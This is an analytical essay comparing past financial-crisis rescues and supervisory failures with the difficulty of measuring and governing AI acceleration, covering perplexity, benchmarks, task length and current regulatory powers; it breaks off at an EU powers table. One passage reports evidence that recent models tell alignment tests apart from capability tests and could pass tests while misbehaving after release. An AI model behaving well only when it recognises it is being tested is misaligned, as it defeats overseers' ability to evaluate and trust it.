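Markets improved after the Treasury announced that it would buy bank shares. From Friday 10 October to Tuesday 14 October 2008, the S&P 500 rose 11 percent and the shares of the first nine banks in the program rose 34 percent. A study by Pietro Veronesi and Luigi Zingales, which Calomiris and Khan review, estimated that the gain in the value of the banks' shares and debt exceeded the cost to taxpayers by $86 billion to $109 billion. The estimate leaves out the further help that Citigroup, Bank of America and AIG needed, some of which investors probably expected. It also includes the effect of the FDIC's debt guarantee, and may include the effect of a program to buy companies' short-term debt, which the Fed gave details of at about the same time.

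Banks in the program increased their lending more than other banks did. However, the Treasury had turned away the weakest applicants, so the banks it accepted might have lent more even without its money. The 21 largest recipients reported almost $2.3 trillion of new loans by July 2009, but that figure is their total new lending rather than an increase, so it is weak evidence of TARP's effect.

The Treasury approved hundreds of banks quickly, sometimes on old information. GAO found that a quarter of the examination ratings used were more than a year old. About 12 percent of the approved banks it checked had warning signs such as a poor rating or weak finances. Of those, 39 percent later missed at least one dividend payment to the government, compared with 20 percent of all participants. Another study found that a bank was 9.1 percentage points more likely to win approval if one of its directors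 had worked at the Treasury or a banking regulator. Banks with political connections also performed worse afterwards, which makes it less likely that the Treasury favored them for their quality.

### Deposits after the March 2023 rescue

GAO tracked deposits at other banks before and after the rescue. Banks outside the 25 largest lost deposits for two weeks after 8 March. The outflow slowed in the first week after the failures and stopped in the second. The largest banks gained deposits at first, but less than the smaller banks lost. By December, the smaller banks' deposits were just below their earlier level.

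Investors took longer to calm down. The price of insuring the debt of regional banks similar to SVB and Signature kept rising until the end of March and mostly stayed above its 2022 level for the rest of 2023. First Republic failed on 1 May despite the rescue.

GAO concluded that protecting depositors had probably helped to prevent further instability, but that nobody can know how deposits would have moved without that protection. It also could not separate the effect of this protection from that of the Bank Term Funding Program (BTFP), which the Fed announced at the same time. Expected swings in share prices rose less in March 2023 than on several occasions in 2022. This could mean either that the rescue worked before the panic reached other markets or that the danger was smaller than officials feared.

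### Evidence on moral hazard

GAO also reviewed 18 studies on moral hazard and interviewed four academics, and found general agreement that protecting all deposits can lead banks to take more risk and gives large depositors less reason to monitor their bank. Most of the studies were written before March 2023, so they don't measure how much that month's rescue changed behavior. Calomiris and Khan likewise consider TARP's moral hazard costs real but hard to measure.

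Jaremski and colleagues draw a bolder lesson from 1933, when the government distinguished between strong and weak banks, and places whose banks reopened late recovered just as fast as others. If that holds generally, officials could let badly run banks suffer for their mistakes with little harm to the economy. Modern officials often help strong and weak banks alike because they fear that singling out the weak ones would frighten depositors and slow the recovery.

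In 1933 every bank was closed while regulators decided which were sound, so nobody could run on a bank that looked weak, but in 2008 and 2023 the banks stayed open. The closest modern test of naming weak banks while they stayed open came in May 2009, when US regulators announced that 10 of the 19 largest banks needed more capital, about $75 billion in total. The announcement did not cause a run because regulators had credibly promised public money to any bank that could not raise enough privately. No bank ended up taking money from the program set up for this.

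### Three mistakes officials could contain

Some hurried decisions were later reversed or challenged. Officials dropped TARP's original plan within six weeks and changed course on SVB's uninsured depositors in two days. A Swiss court took two and a half years to rule against the write-off of Credit Suisse's bonds. Four other decisions had side effects that officials missed. The damage depended largely on how long each decision bound the government.

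The Treasury corrected its guarantee of money market funds fastest. The guarantee it announced on 19 September 2008 had no limit on the amount covered for each investor, while insurance for bank deposits at the time stopped at $100,000. A customer with $1 million in a bank could therefore protect all of it by moving it to a money market fund, which might also pay more interest. Bankers and the FDIC complained immediately that the guarantee would drain deposits from banks. On 21 September the Treasury limited the guarantee to money that investors had held in the funds at the close of business on 19 September.

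The Treasury's 2008 guarantee of money market funds stopped the run on the funds without rewarding people for moving money out of their banks. It expired a year later without paying a claim, and the Treasury kept about $1.2 billion in fees. Congress disliked the improvised use of the Treasury's emergency reserve and barred the Treasury, in the TARP law, from using it for another such guarantee.

On the same day, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) banned short selling of 799 financial companies' shares. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back later at a lower price. The SEC wanted to stop such sales from driving down bank share prices. But dealers in options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price, sell short to protect themselves against losses, and the SEC had to amend its order within days so that they could keep trading. It also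 let stock exchanges add companies to the ban, which grew to cover nearly 1,000.

The ban ended on 8 October. *Shackling Short Sellers* (Boehmer, Jones and Zhang, 2013) found that short selling of the largest companies on the list had fallen by about 77 percent. Those companies' shares also became more expensive to trade, because the gap between buying and selling prices widened. The SEC could not refund what investors lost during the ban. Bank shares had jumped on the first day, but investors were also learning about the money market guarantee and the plan for TARP, so the ban may have had little to do with the rise. In December 2008 the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, said that the costs seemed to outweigh the benefits and that the agency would not do it again.

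The flaw in the BTFP took about nine months to appear. Its interest rate fell once investors expected the Fed to cut rates, so in January 2024 a bank could borrow at about 4.9 percent and earn 5.4 percent by leaving the money at the Fed. On $1 billion, the bank could make nearly $14,000 a day at almost no risk, because it could repay the loan early if the Fed cut its deposit rate.

Outstanding loans rose from about $114 billion in late November to about $168 billion on 24 January, when the Fed set a minimum rate for new loans. Banks that had already borrowed kept their low rates for up to a year. Even so, the program had already done its original job, and the Fed could close the gap without asking Congress.

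### Ireland's two-year guarantee

Ireland's government made a much larger commitment that it could not easily withdraw. On the night of 29 September 2008, two weeks after Lehman's bankruptcy, Anglo Irish Bank was running out of cash. Prime Minister Brian Cowen met Finance Minister Brian Lenihan, the central bank, the financial regulator and other officials, and by morning they had agreed to guarantee almost everything that six Irish banks owed.

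*The Guarantee*, by the Joint Committee of Inquiry into the Banking Crisis, reconstructs the night mainly from witnesses' memories because nobody took official minutes. Lenihan at first wanted to nationalize Anglo, and officials had already drafted a law to do so. Witnesses disagree about whether Cowen overruled him. Kevin Cardiff, a senior finance official, noted at the time that the government's advisers at Merrill Lynch and the national debt agency would probably oppose a broad guarantee. Jean-Claude Trichet, the president of the European Central Bank, testified that he learned about the guarantee from the media.

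The guarantee also grew during the night. A draft press release from Ireland's central bank, which reached a finance official at 9:11 p.m., described a six-month guarantee of deposits and interbank loans. The final *Credit Institutions (Financial Support) Scheme 2008* (2008) lasted two years and also covered the banks' bonds, including some subordinated debt, whose holders normally lose money before other lenders do. An economist Cowen telephoned that night had advised him to keep any guarantee as short as possible.

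Officials had already listed a general guarantee as an option in January, February and June 2008, according to The Irish Times' *Five things we've learned from the report*. But they had not examined the banks' loans closely enough to know what losses the state might have to cover. On 28 September, Merrill Lynch told the government that all the Irish banks were profitable and well capitalized, apart from their shortage of cash.

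Officials began to learn otherwise within weeks. On 9 October they hired the accounting firm PwC to examine the six banks' loans, according to the Joint Committee of Inquiry into the Banking Crisis' *Post-Guarantee Developments*. The ten largest borrowers owed the banks a total of €17.7 billion. Independent valuers then valued the property behind some of the largest development loans at five of the banks at about €19.6 billion, compared with the banks' own figure of €27.4 billion. PwC's estimates were also too optimistic. In one scenario, it estimated that the six banks would lose about €32 billion on their loans, but the state eventually had to put €64.2 billion into them.

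The government did not formally bring the banks into the scheme until 24 October, so it had 24 days to change the terms or leave a bank out. Cardiff told the inquiry that doing so would have been extraordinarily risky, because depositors had immediately started bringing in money, relying on the promise. He said that in practice it was already too late to turn back. The scheme's six-monthly reviews could not solve this problem either.

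The guarantee brought cash back to the banks for a time, but by January 2009 it was barely working. It also drew billions of euros out of Ulster Bank, a British-owned competitor that it did not cover. Worse, it made failing banks harder to close. Patrick Honohan, who later became governor of Ireland's central bank, said the guarantee left the banking system in "suspended animation for two years". He explained that liquidating a bank would have forced the government to repay its guaranteed debts immediately.

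The €64.2 billion does not measure the cost of the guarantee, because the banks had made most of the bad loans before September 2008 and the government would probably have had to rescue some of the banks anyway. Former officials also argued that letting Anglo fail could have brought down the other banks. A shorter guarantee, or one limited to deposits, would have made it easier for the government to make bondholders share the losses once it knew how large they were. In 2010 Ireland needed an €85 billion program from the European Union and the International Monetary Fund, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. By then the government had extended its support for bank borrowing past the original end date.

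## The signals officials acted on, and those AI acceleration would give

On the night Ireland guaranteed its banks, the government knew that Anglo Irish Bank was running out of cash but had little idea what its loans were worth. Officials in most of these crises likewise could see a run clearly once it had started, but the earlier signs were easy to dismiss or argue about. Researchers and companies already have several ways to measure AI acceleration, but it is unclear whether any of them would ever be as hard to dispute as a run.

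### A bank that cannot pay

SVB's customers withdrew $42 billion on Thursday 9 March 2023, about 24 percent of the deposits the bank had held at the end of 2022. On Friday morning the bank expected requests for another $100 billion that day, which would have brought the total to 81 percent. Staff at the San Francisco Fed told GAO that SVB did not have enough collateral to borrow what it needed from the discount window. Officials could see that the bank would fail by comparing what customers were asking for with the cash it could raise, without having to value its bonds or judge its strategy.

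A run also sets a deadline, because banks pay each other through accounts at the Fed and are not supposed to leave those accounts overdrawn overnight. Signature's account was overdrawn late on Friday afternoon. Investors could also see trouble in the falling share prices of regional banks.

Even then, officials had incomplete information. FDIC staff said Signature's managers struggled to work out how much they needed to borrow. Officials also could not tell from withdrawals at two banks which others would fail. Over the weekend, they collected figures on other banks' deposit outflows, cash, investments and borrowing capacity, according to GAO, but they still had to make a forecast.

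### Five years of warnings

SVB's assets grew by 198 percent from 2019 to 2021 and Signature's by 134 percent, compared with a median of 33 percent at 19 similar banks. At the end of 2021, uninsured deposits equaled about 80 percent of assets at both banks, roughly twice the typical share. Examiners noticed many of the resulting problems but hardly changed the banks' ratings. US examiners rate banks from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), both overall and in specific areas such as liquidity, the ability to meet withdrawals.

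| | SVB overall | SVB liquidity | Signature overall | Signature liquidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2019 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2020 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2021 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2022 | 3 | 2 | unfinished | unfinished |
| 11 March 2023 | unfinished | unfinished | 5 | 5 |

In 2018, examiners wrote that SVB's funding was concentrated and might be withdrawn at short notice, but still gave its liquidity the top rating. In 2020 they found that the bank's stress tests revealed little about a cash shortage lasting 30 days or less. A review in August 2021 found "foundational shortcomings" in the bank's planning. The Fed lowered SVB's overall rating in June 2022 and began drafting an informal enforcement agreement, but had not finished it when the bank failed. At Signature, the FDIC had asked in 2019 for a better plan for a cash shortage and was still waiting for one in March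 2023. It was considering tougher action for the second quarter of that year.

In its own review, the Fed admitted that supervisors kept gathering evidence of SVB's weaknesses while delaying stronger action, according to Bank Director's *Expect Examiner Escalation*. Fed officials said SVB had three times as many open supervisory concerns as the average bank in its group. One reason for the delay may be that nothing obliged supervisors to act. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) found that the Fed's procedures told examiners to consider the number of concerns, but not how many should lead to enforcement. Fed officials replied that stricter criteria would leave examiners less room to deal with new kinds of risk.

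That defense looks weak in the case of SVB, where examiners had plenty of discretion to act and used little of it. But GAO studied two banks that had failed, so its evidence can't show how many banks with equally long lists of problems survived, or how often a stricter rule would have punished a bank that was in no danger.

### Why the legal triggers came too late

Congress created an automatic trigger in 1991, called prompt corrective action. Regulators must sort banks into five categories by their capital and impose harsher measures as it falls. But capital often falls only after a bank is already in trouble. At the end of 2022, SVB's official capital figures left out more than $15 billion of losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, equal to 89 percent of its highest-quality capital. GAO found that both SVB and Signature had strong capital measures that year.

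GAO had warned about this in 2011 and urged regulators to consider triggers based on unsafe practices as well as capital. The regulators set up a working group and raised some capital thresholds in 2013, but did not add other triggers. The Dodd-Frank Act also required the Fed to write rules for early intervention using a wider range of measures. The Fed proposed a rule in 2012 but never finished it. In 2024 GAO asked Congress to require the new triggers, and it reports that Congress had not acted by February 2026. In August 2026 Fed staff were still reviewing their procedures for escalating concerns.

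A regulator could use market prices as a trigger, since they change by the minute, but they can reflect only what traders know. In 1998, other traders did not know how large LTCM's positions were. Prices also give false alarms. Expected swings in share prices rose more at times in 2022, when no US bank failed, than in March 2023, so a regulator relying on them would have reacted to the wrong events in 2022 and perhaps missed the bank failures in 2023.

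### Measuring AI acceleration

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, do not give outsiders data comparable to banks' daily deposit figures. Outsiders rely instead on the measures below.

| Measure | Who holds the data | When outsiders learn it | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research done by AI | The developer | When it chooses to publish | Change what counts as research or as human help |
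| Algorithmic efficiency | The developer, though outsiders can estimate it | After they have tested a released model | Keep the computing power it used secret |
| Task length | Testers with access to the model | After testing | Train the model on similar tasks |
| Benchmark scores | Anyone who can use the model | Usually after release | Train the model for the tests |
| Compute (computing power) | The developer and its suppliers | When one of them reports it | Divide a large project into smaller training runs |
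| Perplexity | The developer | When it chooses to publish | Change the test text or how the model splits up words |

The first measure is closest to what a regulator would want to know. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in a text reposted by 53AI that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI research. It has since published figures on how much of its AI research AI performs, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides its compute. It also says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will give outside evaluators access to its internal data. Bank examiners had somewhat similar access to SVB's data and still acted too late.

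OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has released figures that give mixed evidence of acceleration. In mid-August 2026 its researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, Fortune (2026) reported, though more experiments don't necessarily produce more progress. And among the tasks that AI agents successfully completed in four to eight hours, more than half needed a human to step in at least once.

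Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a model needs to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates it by comparing models' abilities with data on the compute used to train them, so errors in the compute data make its estimates wrong too. If outsiders think a model took four times as much compute as it did, they will miss a fourfold gain in efficiency.

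Outsiders seem to have guessed too high. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations each, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of those models were among the most capable available at release. Compute alone is therefore a poor warning signal, because it would miss progress that comes from using the same chips more efficiently.

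METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete by how long a skilled person would need. It first estimated that this length doubled every seven months. It suspected that progress had sped up in 2024, but had only six data points. *METR Time Horizons* describes a later update with more models, which put the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year instead of threefold. By the time METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, it had too few long tasks to find the model's limit, and could say only that it was "at least" 16 hours.

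Benchmark scores also began rising faster. Epoch AI found that the best score on an index combining many tests grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. However, progress on one coding test, WeirdML V2, showed no change of pace. Epoch AI suggests that this may be because models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not been training for. If so, the faster progress was real but mostly in areas where developers had concentrated their training. Faster gains on two benchmarks at the same time may then not be independent evidence, since developers train for much the same skills in both.

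### The argument over perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that all developers track a single measure, how well a model predicts text before any further training. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and estimates how likely each possible next token is. This measure, called perplexity, falls as the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next.

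Developers usually quote pretraining loss, a logarithmic measure of the typical probability a model gives the correct token. A loss of 0.9 means that probability is 41 percent, and a loss of 0.7 means it is about 50 percent. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss on OpenAI's test reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. He wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on this number, that they will not cross until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI.

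He also published OpenAI's figures for 13 models, measured on code kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that the loss began falling seven times as fast in February 2026, going from about 0.022 a year to about 0.156. This cut the time needed for a drop of 0.1 from four and a half years to less than eight months.

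The public learned of this nine months after the bend. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the bend might be an artifact of how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test used only a small amount of text.

On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, with safeguards required before each increase (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They would loosen the limits as safety techniques improve, according to Faisal (2026), *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

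Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but he saw three problems with using it as a limit:

- Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practice tasks and receive rewards for success.
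- Developers can change the number by changing how they train the model or format the test.
- A limit on loss would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

Strong evidence supports his first objection. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of ability, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score (137 against 149). Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. An alarm based on loss would not have gone off in 2024, when Epoch AI's index was speeding up.

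The second problem also makes companies hard to compare, even if nobody is cheating. Suppose a model gives a word a 25 percent chance of coming next. If the word is a single token, the loss is 1.39. If the model splits it into two tokens and gives each a 50 percent chance, the loss is 0.69 per token, though the prediction is no better. Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so comparing their loss per token would be misleading. Each company can still compare its own models over time.

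Kaplan would combine several measures, including general ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He offered to work with OpenAI on these measures. His charts also included progress that outsiders had not seen, from three unreleased models dated August, September and November. The November model was much more capable than any model Anthropic sold.

### Is there no clear signal?

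AI gives signals, and some are as large as the ones bank supervisors had. SVB grew six times as fast as similar banks before it failed, and OpenAI's loss began falling seven times as fast as before. Officials could not tell from either number what would happen next or when they had to act. People can detect AI acceleration, but the claim that AI offers no clear signal is more convincing for the acute stage. A bank in a run defaults on its depositors at a known hour, while faster research gives a developer a better model without any comparable default.

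An agreed limit on perplexity would create such a moment by rule, much as prompt corrective action does for banks, and it could fail in the same way. Capital is precise and easy to write into law, but SVB's capital looked healthy while the bank was in serious trouble. Watching several measures would reduce that risk, but they would sometimes conflict, as loss and benchmarks did in 2024. Someone would then have to decide which to rely on, and supervisors with that kind of discretion waited too long at SVB.

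If an AI system caused serious, visible damage, the public would know about it without needing a company's private data, and legislators might act as quickly as Congress did in 1933. Officials could also treat an accident at one developer as a warning about others, just as SVB's failure led them to look at banks with similar customers.

But an incident in which AI did harm would not show that AI was improving faster, since criminals could shut down a hospital with a two-year-old model. Investigators might also need weeks to find the cause, whereas the Fed could see Signature's overdraft the same day. And research could speed up dramatically inside a company without any accident.

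Testing before release is supposed to reveal dangers before they cause an incident. But in November 2026, METR published evidence that recent models are increasingly able to distinguish tests of their alignment (whether they behave as intended) from tests of their ability. Often they notice that the test environment looks fake. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could pass every test, and the first clear sign of a problem would then come after its release.

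## Why central banks and treasuries could act within days

Supervisors did little with years of warnings about SVB, but officials protected its depositors within 54 hours of its failure. Many of the rescues since 1933 followed the same pattern. The table compares the times for nine decisions, but only roughly, because they are measured from different kinds of event.

| Decision | Starting event | Time to decision | Legal power | Who had to agree | Public money | Prior plan | Later reversal |
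|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank holiday, 1933 | Michigan closes its banks | 20 days | Doubtful 1917 law, confirmed afterwards | The President | Fed loans, RFC share purchases | Draft bills and proclamation | None |
| LTCM, 1998 | First meeting with creditors | under 2 days | None needed | 14 firms and the fund's partners | None | None | None |
| Northern Rock guarantee, 2007 | BBC reports emergency loan | under 4 days | Standing power | The Chancellor | Guarantee, central bank loans | None | None |
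| Lehman, 2008 | Firms meet at New York Fed | under 3 days, to bankruptcy | Section 13(3), which the Fed said it could not use | Barclays, its shareholders, British regulators, other firms | None offered | None without a buyer | None |
| Money market guarantee, 2008 | Lehman's bankruptcy | 4 days | Standing power | Executive branch only | Treasury's emergency reserve | Not in the Treasury's memo | Narrowed after 2 days |
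| TARP, 2008 | Lehman's bankruptcy | 18 days | New law | 218 representatives, 60 senators, the President | $700 billion | Ten-page memo | Asset purchases dropped after 40 days |
| Irish guarantee, 2008 | Evening crisis meeting | overnight | Promise first, law later | Prime minister and cabinet | Guarantee of most debts of six banks | Listed as an option | None, later extended |
| SVB depositors, 2023 | Bank closes | 54 hours | Standing power | About ten officials | FDIC's insurance fund | Living will, little used | None |
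| Credit Suisse, 2023 | Saudi shareholder rules out investing more | just over 4 days | Emergency ordinance | Seven ministers, a six-member delegation, two banks | Up to 257 billion francs | Resolution plan, not used | Bond write-off ruled unlawful, appeal pending |

### Legal powers

The best evidence that standing powers save time is the Treasury's response to the panic after Lehman's bankruptcy. It guaranteed money market funds under existing powers, while TARP, which required a new law, took two weeks longer. Swagel (2015), in *Legal, Political, and Institutional Constraints on the Financial Crisis Policy Response*, adds that officials had no authority to take over a large insurer or investment bank.

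Officials still have to be willing to use their powers. In early 1933 the Fed could have bought government bonds on a large scale, which would have put cash into the banks. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, whose history of American money Wigmore cites, blame the banks' shortage of cash on the Fed's failure to do this. If Wigmore is right that people were also running from the dollar, they might have exchanged some of that cash for gold, and the purchases might not have worked. But the Fed was also slow to suspend its own gold requirement, even when the New York Fed fell below it.

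Mississippi is a cleaner test because the Federal Reserve Act had split the state between two Reserve Banks, Atlanta and St. Louis, which worked under the same law. When a panic began in 1930, Atlanta sped up its loans to banks and rushed money to towns with bank runs. It also encouraged its member banks to lend to banks outside the Federal Reserve System. The leaders in St. Louis took a narrower view of their duty, according to NBER's *Banking Crises and the Federal Reserve as a Lender of Last Resort*. *Monetary Intervention Mitigated Banking Panics during the Great Depression* (Richardson and Troost, 2009) found that banks in Atlanta's part of the state were more likely to survive.

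Using a power doesn't guarantee success either. SVB, Signature and First Republic all asked the Fed for cash in 2023 and still failed. In *Lender of Last Resort*, Scott and Kortje attribute the failures partly to operational and procedural problems.

Governments can also create a power they lack, as the Swiss did with their emergency ordinance. In *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, the legal scholars Posner and Vermeule compare 2008 with the aftermath of the September 11 attacks and argue that politics mattered more than legal limits, since Congress gave the executive large new powers both times. Their argument fits TARP's eventual passage, but not the delay before it.

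### Money that needs no vote

The FDIC could protect SVB's and Signature's uninsured depositors immediately because it had its own insurance fund and didn't need Congress to approve the spending. The Congressional Research Service puts the cost at $16.7 billion on the latest estimate. The FDIC refilled the fund by charging 110 other banks.

LTCM's creditors needed no public money, and they agreed on a rescue faster than officials did in most of the other cases. At Northern Rock, the Bank of England had money ready on the first day, but news of its loan started the run. Having public money ready speeds up a rescue only if the rescue depends on it and it reassures people.

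### Few people, tight deadlines and inside knowledge

About ten people had to agree to the rescue of SVB's depositors and the lending program announced with it, compared with about 280 for TARP. The ten were five Fed governors, four of the FDIC's five directors and the Treasury Secretary.

By 2008 the main American officials also knew each other well. Swagel recalls that Paulson had revived the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, which dated from the 1987 stock market crash. The heads of the Treasury, the Fed, the SEC and the CFTC met there regularly, and their staff were in routine contact. These relationships did not save Lehman, because the missing approvals had to come from London.

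The hardest case for this explanation is March 1933, when Hoover and Roosevelt were in the same city and could not agree on a proclamation that both thought might be necessary. The central bankers were also divided. Awalt writes that Chicago's larger banks ordered about $100 million in gold from their own Reserve Bank to keep it from going to New York. A small group decides quickly if its members want the same thing, but it may also decide badly, as Ireland's ministers did when they took one night to make the most regretted promise in the table.

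Weekends gave officials a deadline and a pause in trading. Those handling Lehman, SVB and Credit Suisse all worked to finish before markets opened on Monday. But Ireland's government decided on a Monday night, and LTCM's creditors agreed on a Wednesday. Deadlines can also pass without a decision. Hoover wrote to the Fed's Board on 2 March 1933 calling for a proclamation before banking hours the next morning (White House, 1933), but none was issued.

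Another explanation is that supervisors already had staff inside the banks. Their reports helped officials sort sound banks from unsound ones in 1933, but did not lead to early action at SVB or Signature. The Fed had no staff inside LTCM but could still act because the fund's partners wanted help and opened their records. Inside knowledge seems to matter most when officials must distinguish between many firms at once, or when a firm does not want to cooperate.

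### Banks that did not want to be rescued

Most of the firms in these cases wanted help or could not survive without it. When the British government rescued Royal Bank of Scotland in October 2008, the bank's chief executive compared the talks to a drive-by shooting, but the bank relied entirely on the Bank of England for cash.

Healthy banks had more choice. For *Structural power and bank bailouts*, Culpepper and Reinke (2014) interviewed senior policymakers to find out why some of these banks took government capital and others refused. The American and British governments wanted every large bank to take part, so that accepting money would not mark a bank as weak. JPMorgan and Wells Fargo did not want the money but took it on 13 October 2008. HSBC refused and said it would go to court if the British government insisted.

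The three banks were in similar health, but they earned their money in different places. Even after buying Wachovia, Wells Fargo made 95 percent of its loans to American borrowers, and JPMorgan did about three-quarters of its business in the United States. HSBC made only about a fifth of its profits in Britain. American regulators could therefore do far more damage to a bank that refused than British regulators could do to HSBC. Paulson's talking points included a warning to reluctant banks that "your regulator will require it in any circumstance". When Wells Fargo's chief executive objected, Paulson pointed to the regulators in the room and said they would call the next day to tell him his bank was short of capital.

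Culpepper and Reinke argue that price does not explain the difference. Britain asked for a dividend of 12 percent and the United States for 5 percent, but they say the American warrants brought the total cost for a healthy bank to about the same level. Barclays also paid private investors more than the government was asking, to avoid having the state as a shareholder. Their theory fits Germany too, where Deutsche Bank earned 27 percent of its income at home and publicly refused government money, but it rests on a handful of banks.

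The American threat worked even though the Treasury had no legal power to make a bank accept capital. Swagel says that anyone who writes that a government should "force" banks to do something should cite the section of law that allows it. Without that authority, Paulson relied on bargaining power, which a government has only over firms that depend on it.

Firms can also gain by doing nothing. Woll (2016) compared national rescue talks and found that banks did best when they stayed disorganized, because the government then had to pay to stabilize the system. LTCM's creditors could not wait for the government to pay, because the Fed had offered them no money.

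### Rescuing a firm and ordering one to stop

When a firm accepts money, officials can rely largely on its consent instead of a legal power. The firm has little reason to sue, and it gives officials the information they ask for. A regulator that orders a firm to stop a profitable activity doesn't have that consent, so it needs a clear legal power, evidence that will survive a challenge in court, and a way to check that the firm obeys. The firm loses money every day it complies, which gives it a reason to sue, and it can pay for lawyers.

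Seizing a bank lies between the two. The owners may object, but their bank cannot pay its depositors, so they have little left to defend and no realistic way to stay in business. The bank's customers gain because they soon get their insured money.

Officials have sometimes restrained healthy firms just as quickly. Roosevelt's 1933 proclamation closed sound banks along with weak ones, and the SEC banned short selling of financial shares four days after Lehman's bankruptcy. Both orders were short and applied to everyone, and compliance was easy to check. The 1933 closure also benefited sound banks by protecting them from runs.

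An order that singles out one healthy firm for months would have none of these advantages. The lawsuits over Credit Suisse's bonds show the legal risk of taking something valuable from people without their consent.

During an AI acceleration, a frontier developer would probably be in HSBC's position rather than SVB's, with customers, eager investors and a better product every few months. If it did not need rescuing, a regulator would have nothing to offer in exchange for a pause. The speed of bank rescues is therefore weak evidence that a government could stop such a company as quickly.

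### Chatham House's account of 2008

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, ask what a future AI crisis could achieve. They compare the 2008 financial crisis with the COVID-19 pandemic and WannaCry, a 2017 attack by malicious software that infected more than 200,000 computers in a day. Chatham House gives four reasons for the quick response in 2008:

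- The harm was shared. All the major economies had failing banks and frozen credit at the same time, so they had similar reasons to cooperate.
- Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 group of large economies already existed.
- Officials understood how one bank's failure spreads to others, and had a common language for discussing it.
- Emergency powers concentrated authority in a few hands and bypassed people who could normally block a decision.

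During the pandemic, by contrast, governments argued about where the virus came from and whom to blame, and the World Health Organization could not enforce its advice.

The point about existing institutions fits the rescues best. Even TARP, which was new, relied on the Treasury to run it and on bank regulators to judge applicants. The other three points fit less well. Britain would not risk its taxpayers' money on Lehman despite the shared harm, and Ireland's guarantee drew deposits away from a British-owned competitor. Experts knew how a bank failure could spread but could not agree whether Lehman was solvent. Authority over TARP was not concentrated, because it needed approval from Congress, and the House rejected it once. WannaCry also fits poorly, because an independent researcher with no official authority stopped it that evening by buying a domain name.

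Chatham House focuses mainly on whether a crisis produces lasting international rules, which can take years. It notes criticism that the 2008 response strengthened unelected experts and financial regulators, and that poorer countries had little say in the rules that followed.

The political scientist Philip Wallach wrote that U.S. officials pieced together legal powers and "often sought legitimacy as an afterthought", in a passage that Zaring quotes in a review of Wallach's book. But in Law & Liberty's *The Adhoc-racy and the Rule of Law in the 2008 Financial Crisis*, Wallach says that using the Treasury's reserve worked and that few citizens regret it. He objects more to the government's continuing failure to explain what principles it was following.

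Broad powers also tempt officials to act too soon. The Congressional Research Service warns of "itchy trigger fingers" and suggests that other banks might have withstood the withdrawals of March 2023 without the rescue. Legislators who think officials went too far can slow the next response. Scott recalls in *An Essay on The Fed and the U.S. Treasury* that a 2009 Senate bill would have removed many banks from the Fed's supervision. Congress dropped that idea but restricted the Fed's emergency lending.

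Chatham House chose three famous crises and says its chapter is "not a comprehensive crisis audit". The nine decisions in the table are also famous, and all come from finance. Fewer memoirs and inquiries cover crises that faded before anyone acted, so nobody knows how often officials had the same powers, money and contacts but did nothing. This is less of a problem for the Mississippi study, which compares ordinary banks on two sides of a line that officials drew long before the panic.

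## What governments can order AI developers to do today

As of December 2026, the European Union has the broadest written powers over frontier developers, including the power to order a model off its market. California requires developers to report dangerous incidents, the US government controls where advanced chips go, and China reviews AI services before they open to the public. None of these laws clearly lets a regulator order a company to stop training a model or to stop using one for its own research.

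### European powers over models on the market

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It requires developers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale hacking or people losing control of a model. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office.

The duties began on 2 August 2025 and the enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, under the timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not delay the powers over general-purpose models.

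The table lists what the Commission must establish before using each power. The conditions come from the European Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93*, and from its procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026).

| Power | What the Commission must establish | Minimum delay |
|---|---|---|
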